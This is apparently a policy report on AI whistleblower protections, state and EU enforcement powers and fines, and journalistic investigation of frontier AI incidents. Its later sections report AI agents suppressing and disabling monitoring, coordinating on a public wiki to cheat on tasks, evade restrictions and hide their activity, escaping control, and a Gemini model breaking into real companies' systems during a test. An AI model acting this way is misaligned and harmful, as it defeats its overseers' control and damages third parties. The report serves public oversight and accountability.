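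**US securities law** is useful when a company has deceived its investors. If a developer tells them that it monitors all its agents and an employee knows that it doesn't, the employee can report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Employees can't use this law to report a dangerous model if the company has been honest with investors about it. The SEC's whistleblower programme pays between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, the programme protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC itself.

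| | Whom it protects | Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Covered employees | Protected if it is a catastrophic risk | Not protected |
| **California's general law** | Employees | Not protected | Not protected |
| **New York's general law** | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |
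| **Illinois's general law** | Employees | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |
| **EU Directive** | Workers in a broad sense, including former staff and contractors | Not protected unless it also breaches EU law | Protected in limited circumstances |
| **US securities law** | People who report to the SEC | Not protected | Not protected |

California is the only one of the three states whose frontier law has a whistleblower chapter already in force, yet it gives the billing engineer less protection than the general laws of New York and Illinois do. SB 53 strengthened protection for a small group of safety staff but did not change it for most of their colleagues.

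### The proposed federal Act

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap, but Congress has not passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026. A single senator can block that procedure, and the bill was still pending in November.

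The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. They could report two kinds of problem:

- **security vulnerabilities**, meaning failures that could let someone, including a foreign power, steal AI technology;
- **AI violations**, which include breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

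Under the bill, a reasonable belief would be enough for protection. A former employee could therefore report that a company was ignoring a serious danger that broke no law, which SB 53 does not clearly allow. Whistleblowers would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward, though The Legal 500 notes that someone who reveals fraud against the government may be able to earn one under the False Claims Act.

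The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have won majorities in both chambers, so Grassley will probably lose his chairmanship. More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party group on AI safety. The new leaders also seem keen to act on AI, but it is unclear whether they will make whistleblowers a priority. Employees can't rely on the bill for protection unless it becomes law.

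### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led up to this. The three had warned colleagues about new designs for models that might write down less of their reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor. In August, Balesni and others wrote a proposal for companies to agree to avoid such designs. He shared it with colleagues, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt,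 then at Redwood Research, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected that its model designs had reached him. About a week later it called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

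OpenAI denies dismissing the three researchers for speaking out. Its research leaders say they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers have described, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company also told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has also said it agrees with the researchers' recommendations on monitoring models and working with outside assessors.

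The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies being the source for The Information's story. Korbak says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three say they talked with board members and top executives about their outside contacts.

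Wang says OpenAI told her that it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the email, or its explanation may have changed.

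None of the three is publicly known to have filed a legal claim. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI is no substitute for a whistleblower claim, because it rests on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### How a claim would fare under SB 53

Korbak and Balesni would have a good argument that they were covered employees, since they helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had escaped. Cal OES's view that the attack fell short of a critical safety incident wouldn't matter much, because the definition is about responsibility for the *risk* of such incidents. Whether Wang was covered depends on what her safety work involved.

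The researchers' concerns are harder to bring under the Act. A model that hides its reasoning might escape its developer's control, which is one of the Act's three routes to catastrophe. But OpenAI could say that the researchers were arguing about the whole industry's direction and had not identified a specific danger from OpenAI's own activities. Emails that named a particular OpenAI model and explained how it could evade monitoring would make their case much stronger.

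Protection depends most on who receives the disclosure. Warnings to managers, and probably to a board member, are protected if the content qualifies. Conversations with Greenblatt or METR are not, even if OpenAI had authorised them. This is a problem for Korbak and Balesni, who say OpenAI told them they were fired for too much contact with outside safety groups, a reason SB 53 allows. Firing someone for talking to an auditor may be unfair and very bad for safety without being retaliation under the Act. To win, they would have to show that their internal warnings also contributed to the firing.

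Several records would help to decide between retaliation and a genuine breach of policy:

- **The policies as they stood in the summer.** A written ban on Signal, or on discussing model designs with METR, would support OpenAI. A rule that it wrote or began to enforce only after the leak would not.
- **Treatment of other staff.** If colleagues who had never raised concerns used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, retaliation becomes more likely.
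- **The investigation file.** It should identify which secret each researcher revealed, to whom and when. Suspicion that Greenblatt knew too much is not enough.
- **The permissions.** Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt, and its limits, should exist in writing somewhere.
- **The decision-makers' messages.** These would show whether executives were complaining about the researchers' warnings before The Information's story appeared.

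The timing supports both sides. The three had been raising concerns for months, but OpenAI dismissed them soon after the leak investigation, which gives it an explanation unrelated to those concerns. Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His firing could show that OpenAI enforces its secrecy rule consistently or that it habitually uses the rule against critics.

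OpenAI has not published enough to prove its account. This is partly excusable, because employers usually keep dismissals private and the details might reveal the secrets OpenAI wants to protect, but a court could examine them confidentially. If the researchers showed that their protected warnings contributed to their dismissal, SB 53's burden of proof would require more from OpenAI than a vague reference to a "pattern of misconduct", the phrase quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

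Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may already have affected other staff. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. Clear rules would help employees know which conversations could get them fired. For example, when Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own staff to share information with them, except for a few categories such as model architectures.

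### Did California make the protection too narrow?

Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text supports much of this criticism. Most of a developer's staff are not covered employees, the Act does not make clear whether contractors are covered, and a report that doesn't point to a violation is protected only if the danger is enormous. But "illusion" is too strong, because an assessor who writes to the attorney general has real protection, including a burden of proof that favours her and a chance of getting her job back quickly.

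AI companies have argued in their lobbying that broad whistleblower protection would put valuable and dangerous secrets at risk. The concern has some basis. The designs of leading models are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments, and The Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

That is a decent reason to keep journalists off the list of recipients, but a poor one to limit which employees can write to the attorney general. His office could keep a secret equally confidential whether it came from a risk assessor or a billing engineer. If more employees were eligible, his office would have more reports to read, and some would be mistaken, but New York and Illinois already accept those drawbacks.

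The OpenAI dismissals show that outside safety groups are the difficult case. These groups can understand a technical warning better than most officials can, but each one that receives confidential information might leak it. California could add a short list of approved evaluators to the permitted recipients, require them to keep disclosures confidential, and start with the auditors it will designate under SB 813. An employee could then take a technical concern to someone qualified to judge it without having to trust the company or the press.

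## What regulators can demand and punish

After a whistleblower writes to the attorney general, officials still have to get the documents that would prove or disprove the allegation, and then convince a court. In California and New York, one office collects the companies' routine filings, and a different office can sue a company that fails to follow its safety framework.

| Authority | What arrives without asking | What it can compel |
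|---|---|---|
| **California: Cal OES** | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Nothing more under SB 53 |
| **California: attorney general** | Reports from covered employees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
| **New York: DIGIT** | Registrations, incident reports and internal-use summaries | Further reports, if it writes a rule requiring them |
| **New York: attorney general** | Incident reports that DIGIT passes on | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
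| **Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general** | Incident reports; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Documents, through the attorney general's general consumer-fraud powers |
| **EU: AI Office** | Frameworks, Model Reports and serious-incident reports from the Code's signatories | Documents, information and access to models |

If California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) thinks a company left something out of an incident report, it can ask for the missing information, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to answer. The agency's best option is to pass the report to the attorney general. In the EU, the AI Office reads companies' filings and can also demand information missing from them.

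### California: from a tip to a lawsuit

SB 53 gave California's attorney general new duties to enforce against AI companies but no new investigative powers. He relies on the state's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments issue subpoenas before a lawsuit is filed. A case might begin with an employee's report, a newspaper story or a referral from Cal OES. His office can ask the company questions, open a formal investigation and then issue a subpoena.

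If a company doesn't fully comply with a subpoena from California's attorney general, he can ask a judge to enforce it. He can also sue and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. If he proves a violation of SB 53, the court sets the fine.

The case against OpenAI went through these stages quickly. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the company looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued on 16 November, about six and a half weeks after the subpoena.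 His office said that OpenAI had still not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The drawback of suing this early is that Bonta had to file before seeing most of the evidence. His complaint makes its allegations "on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff expects to prove later. But a fight over a subpoena can take months and produces only documents, whereas a lawsuit can also produce a court order.

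His office also needs people who can understand what it receives. Jenner & Block's client alert *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". One expert will be able to review only a small share of the transcripts if OpenAI hands over as many as METR faced.

### New York and Illinois

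As a first step, New York requires large developers to register through the state's portal by 1 January 2027. They must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information materially changes, according to the National Law Review guide.

Missing or false filings can cost a company $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A company that ignored the requirement throughout 2027 would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

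For more serious breaches, such as failing to report an incident or follow a framework, the attorney general has to sue. Her new enforcement unit will presumably handle these cases, and New York's Executive Law already lets her subpoena companies that she suspects of repeated fraud or illegality. The RAISE Act gives nobody else a right to sue over violations, but it doesn't affect other legal remedies.

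New York has also arranged for the evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, to review companies' frameworks with DIGIT. California's SB 53 does not assign this review to anyone, so a framework that omits a required topic could stay on a company's website until an outsider complained.

Illinois will depend more on its auditors, who can read records that the state won't see. If an auditor finds that a company broke its framework, the attorney general will probably have to get the evidence from the company. He can already issue subpoenas under the state's consumer-fraud law, but he would need to connect the breach to deception or unfairness.

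### What the AI Office can order

The AI Act gives the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, a sequence of increasingly forceful measures:

1. **It receives a warning.** This can come from a Model Report, an incident report or the Commission's scientific panel, which can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members around the start of June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.
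2. **It requests information.** Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must give a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. The Office may talk to the company first.
3. **It evaluates the model**, if the documents aren't enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
4. **It calls for changes.** Under Article 93, these can include new safeguards, restrictions on making the model available, or its withdrawal from the European market.
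5. **It fines the company.** The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond to preliminary findings first and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

Refusing to hand over documents, giving false answers or denying access for an evaluation carries the same maximum fine as releasing a dangerous model. In California, by contrast, a company that stalls on a subpoena mainly risks an order to comply.

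Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains anything like the fourth step. An American state that wants to restrict a model has to get a court order under some other law.

### What the fines would cost

Take a company with yearly turnover of $20 billion.

| | One violation | Three violations | Time the company needs to earn the maximum fine for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California: SB 53** | $1 million | $3 million | 26 minutes |
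| **New York: RAISE Act** | $1 million | $7 million | 26 minutes |
| **EU: AI Act** | $600 million | $600 million in one decision | 11 days |

California would have to prove 600 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to match one maximum European fine. New York would need 201, because it can fine a company up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Regulators rarely impose the maximum on a first offender, so the real gap may be narrower or wider.

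In the American states, the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 doesn't define a violation. Suppose a company releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, claims in the model report that it followed the framework, and repeats the claim to a newspaper. That could be one violation of the framework and two false statements, for a maximum of $3 million. If the model then stays on sale for 90 days, the attorney general might argue that each day is a new violation. The company would reply that it made only one decision. It would have a decent argument, because New York's separate daily penalty for filings shows that legislators can specify a daily fine when they want one.

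New York's higher rate applies to a "subsequent" violation, which might mean any violation after the first, or only one that happens after a court has already penalised the company. For three violations in a single lawsuit, the penalties would total $7 million under the first reading and $3 million under the second.

Fines this small can't deter much by themselves. Suppose the missing safeguard would have delayed the release by a week, and each day of delay would have permanently lost the company $10 million in earnings. Skipping the safeguard gains the company $70 million. Even if the company is certain to be caught, the $1 million fine for one violation equals only about two and a half hours of the model's earnings. In Europe, a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine costs $60 million on average, almost enough to cancel the gain.

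A lawsuit can still harm a company in other ways, because discovery exposes internal emails and a finding against the company could worry investors. By June, for example, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and companies that go public have to tell investors about their serious legal risks. But these harms are hard to predict, and a company under competitive pressure can easily convince itself that they won't happen.

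California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, is the older law and carries the smaller fine, but it may cost companies more. The maximum is $2,500 per violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta is asking for that amount from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But if it counted one misleading statement separately for each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

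The second method has precedent. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising. The penalties were for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

### The enforcement record

No penalty under any of the frontier AI laws is publicly known as of early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and most of the American actions are based on older laws.

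| Who | What they have done | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| **California attorney general** | Investigation and subpoena of OpenAI in September; lawsuit on 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| **Fifteen states, led by Iowa** | Letter demanding information from OpenAI | Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws |
| **Eight states, including Iowa** | Separate lawsuits against OpenAI in October | Consumer-protection laws |
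| **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** | Industry-wide probe, confirmed on 30 September | Not stated; probably the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| **AI Office** | Requests for information in August | The AI Act |

The title page of California's lawsuit against OpenAI lists two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other companies' systems. The public nuisance claim is that the testing endangers the public and that its possible harm outweighs its social value.

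Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing, a count that OpenAI itself gave his office. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK rightly cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the state says it lacks the detail to tell.

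Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too, but that doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI described its testing as safer than it was.

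California likely left SB 53 off the title page partly because Cal OES had already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, which would have made a claim over a missing report awkward. Another likely reason is that SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law the state can ask the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing environments.

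The case could still involve SB 53. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If one of those policies was its safety framework, the failure would violate SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute, such as SB 53 or a law against hacking. An examiner following the case should look for later filings that name the framework.

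The nuisance claim is riskier. OpenAI can argue that a nuisance has to affect the public and that its agents mostly affected a few organisations. The state's best answer is that it shouldn't have to wait for an attack on a hospital before acting, but much of the harm it describes hasn't happened.

The 15-state inquiry is weaker than it sounds because its letter contains only requests. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, the coalition wants OpenAI to preserve relevant records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it can run them safely. The request to preserve records is probably the most useful, because OpenAI would later struggle to explain why it had deleted them.

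Five of those states (Iowa, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) were among the eight that sued in October. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that the suits are largely about what ChatGPT tells children and other vulnerable users. Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Arkansas wants a court to halt testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore settle by changing ChatGPT's parental controls without changing its testing of models.

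The FTC's probe covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that a senior official described it as an effort to uncover dangers to consumers. That wording suggests the agency is relying on Section 5 of the FTC Act, its main consumer-protection power, and it has no federal frontier AI law to enforce instead. The agency can compel documents, so it could learn a great deal. But it would have trouble using Section 5 against a company that is open about its recklessness, unless it could show that the recklessness was unfair to consumers.

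**The AI Office's requests** for information are the only action in the table based directly on a frontier AI law. The Office made them in the month its enforcement powers began. A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. The answers are confidential, so the public may hear nothing more unless the Commission opens a formal case.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other private organisations also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as Bonta's first claim. It cites, among other incidents, an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs can't collect the law's civil penalties and must show that they lost money or property, which may be the hardest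 part of this case. If they succeed, though, the order would cover more of the industry than California's would.

### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

Colorado shows that enforcement of a state AI law can be halted without a judge striking the law down. The state's original AI law dealt with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it in April 2026. On 27 April, the court entered an order, agreed by the parties, that temporarily stops Colorado's attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement. Colorado replaced the law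 in May, but the order also covers the replacement.

The order's protected period depends on a motion that the plaintiff hasn't yet filed. Suppose Colorado adopts its final regulations on 15 January 2027. The plaintiff then has 28 days, until 12 February, to ask the court to block the law. If the court rules on 1 April, the state can't bring cases during the protected period, and it can't later bring them over violations that occurred up to 15 April. By then the new law would have been in force for three and a half months.

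That case shows that a state can lose its ability to investigate while its law stays on the books. It doesn't decide whether SB 53 is valid, because a duty to publish a safety framework raises different legal questions from a rule about hiring software. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC also argues that some state rules on the accuracy of AI outputs conflict with federal law. The statement was still a proposal in mid-October, and SB 53 doesn't regulate the accuracy of ordinary outputs.

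Congress could do much more than the president because a federal statute can override state law, but it has so far declined to pass one. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025, and 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt that November, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*.

The most serious bill is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. It would stop states from regulating the "development" of AI models for three years, but leave them free to regulate deployment. In return, it would create federal transparency duties like those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also require audits by federally licensed organisations, which, unlike Illinois's auditors, would judge whether a company's precautions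 were adequate. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet but doubted it would pass, because Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were sceptical.

Anthropic has its own draft federal law, which would also displace state laws. The company supported SB 53 in 2025, but its co-founder Jack Clark said at the time that federal standards were "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations" (The San Francisco Standard, *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI*, 2025).

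The effect of any of these bills depends on whether it overrides only the frontier AI laws or also general laws when a state applies them to AI. California's lawsuit is about how OpenAI develops and tests models. If a federal ban on state regulation of "development" covered consumer and nuisance law, OpenAI could argue that the state could no longer bring such a case.

### One national rule or several

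The usual argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with several state laws. A large developer with one reportable incident in 2027 would have to report it to three states under two different deadlines. That would be a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and the three laws are so similar that one careful report could satisfy all of them. The argument will get stronger if more states pass laws or if California's next amendments make its law less like the others. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the law's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for other states.

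A better argument is that the federal government could do the job properly. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would give the federal centre that tests AI models $100 million a year. Supporters such as the policy writer Anton Leicht want to start building that capacity now, in case a later Congress produces nothing better.

California also has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites budget projections in which this money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A governor might hesitate to do anything that could drive one of these companies away, though this hasn't stopped Bonta so far.

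The case for state powers rests mostly on Congress's record on AI bills. Kris Kobach, the Republican attorney general of Kansas, said that members had submitted more than 150 and that the vast majority had not had a committee vote. Waiting for Congress would be "foolish", he said in HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Bonta, a Democrat, has argued much the same. Both men have an interest in keeping their own powers, but in September a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, also urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately.

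Having several enforcers is also safer than having one. If the only regulator is a federal agency and the president dislikes AI regulation, enforcement can stop suddenly. If states can also enforce the law, a company has to satisfy dozens of attorneys general from both parties, many of whom acted within months of the Hugging Face attack. The drawback is that enforcers can seek different remedies, as they did in the October lawsuits.

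On balance, a national law with compulsory audits and serious fines would be better than three similar state laws with small fines. But Congress should take away state powers only once the federal replacement is working, and it should leave general consumer law in place. A three-year ban that starts while a new federal agency is still hiring staff would leave companies less supervised than they are now.

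### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it on 22 August 2026. According to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*, the company wanted monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states would set the working rules until Congress did. (Goryachev says the law had been in force for 11 months by then. It had been in force for less than eight.)

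The request addresses a real weakness, since SB 53 requires public reports only when a model is deployed. But both additions concern what companies must do internally. A duty to monitor is much more useful if the state can check the monitoring, and as Goryachev describes the additions, they wouldn't give officials any new power to demand records. Within three months, the attorney general was accusing OpenAI of withholding records.

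CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom told state agencies in September to recommend changes to the law, including wider incident reporting and a "kill switch", which was in the bill he vetoed in 2024. He published the results on 18 November.

| | SB 53 now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety standards** | Each company writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline for all of them |
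| **Incidents to report** | Four narrow categories | A wider range |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 48 hours |
| **Whistleblowers** | Covered employees | Contractors and former employees too |
| **Emergencies** | No power to stop a model | Companies must show they can shut models down, and the state can order it |
| **AI that builds AI** | Frameworks must cover risks from internal use | Companies disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can set limits |

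Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents would probably change the most. If each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control had been reportable and the company had hidden them all, the maximum fine under SB 53 would have been $80 million, even with the current cap of $1 million per violation. If the company had reported them, the state would have learned of each one as it happened, instead of having to investigate to get a total. Drafters would need to exclude tests designed to make a model misbehave.

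According to CalMatters, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. It would help against a stubborn company, but it wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because officials can't order a shutdown when neither they nor the company knows about the problem. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the attorney general's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. For fast incidents, the continuous monitoring that OpenAI proposed would help more.

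Limits on AI that builds AI will be the hardest to write. The danger, as the governor describes it in Random Lengths News, is that a model designs its own successor without human input. Few people would object to limiting that, but an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training software is also using AI to build AI. A state that wanted to limit the first and allow the second would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. The proposed disclosure of computing power is a sensible first step because it would give the state figures to base a limit on.

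Neither the governor's release nor CalMatters' list of recommendations mentions a higher maximum fine or a power for Cal OES to demand documents. If the Legislature adopts only the changes they list, Cal OES will receive more reports and receive them sooner, but it will still need the attorney general's help when a report leaves something out.

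## How journalists and civil society groups investigate

Reporters and watchdog groups can't subpoena anyone, and a company can ignore their emails. Even so, in September 2026 they revealed two incidents that no mandatory report had made public.

### The German wiki and the Gemini break-ins

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for AI agents doing things they shouldn't. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that agents had turned into a message board. The agents used it to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and NDTV carried it as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

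Three pieces of evidence linked the agents to OpenAI. About half had usernames that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The visits are probably the strongest evidence, because an agent can use any username and many companies rent space on Azure.

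The wiki couldn't show what OpenAI's managers knew, so Reuters needed accounts from insiders. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four said efforts to widen an internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false.

Volunteers then joined the search and kept finding new sites that the agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, Fortune (2026) was reporting twelve more.

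The second story came two weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Sabin (2026) explains how in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company, which happened to have the same name as a real one. The test also had internet access by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company, and used login details from a public repository to get into the other two. Google says the model stopped when it identified the companies as real.

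Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, about seven weeks before the public learned of them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but chose not to announce the break-ins because they had done no damage. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them. The comparison is poor because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to attack it.

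California's incident reports would probably not have revealed either case even if the public could read them. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the wiki incident. It is less certain than it sounds that the law didn't apply, because the agents discussed how to evade detection during what *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes as a web research test, which isn't designed to elicit deception. It would still be hard to show that the messages materially increased a catastrophic risk.

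### Working without a subpoena

DseWiki's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, about two months before the researchers found the site. Company documents can disappear just as easily, so it helps to save them both locally and in a public web archive, whose date a company will find hard to dispute. A text-comparison program can then find every edit between saved versions in seconds.

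Journalists and civil society groups also need to check records made by others. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, dates the start of the wiki incident to May 2023. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page gives 24 May 2026. A reporter who relied on the first date could accuse OpenAI of hiding the incident for three years.

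Reporters do better to ask questions that need a fact in reply. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins only after the Journal asked about them. Asking whether Google tests its models safely would have produced a paragraph about its commitment to safety. A more useful question is on what date Irregular told Google that Gemini had entered a real company's systems, and which authority Google then notified. If Google refuses to answer, the reporter can publish the refusal.

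Reuters and the wiki researchers declined to show OpenAI the full report before publication, which let the company say it couldn't "meaningfully respond". They may have had good reasons, since a company that sees a report early can publish its own version first. Sending the main findings with a list of questions and a deadline would have made it harder for OpenAI to avoid answering.

**Investigators can look for other people who know about an incident.** Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, told the public about it before OpenAI did. Victims have their own logs and usually less reason to protect the AI company. California's attorney general publishes notices of data breaches that affect more than 500 state residents, which could help a reporter find a victim that an AI company won't name.

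Investigators can also look for incidents that involve the same contractor. Irregular had been involved in similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have asked Irregular's other customers whether the same thing had happened to them.

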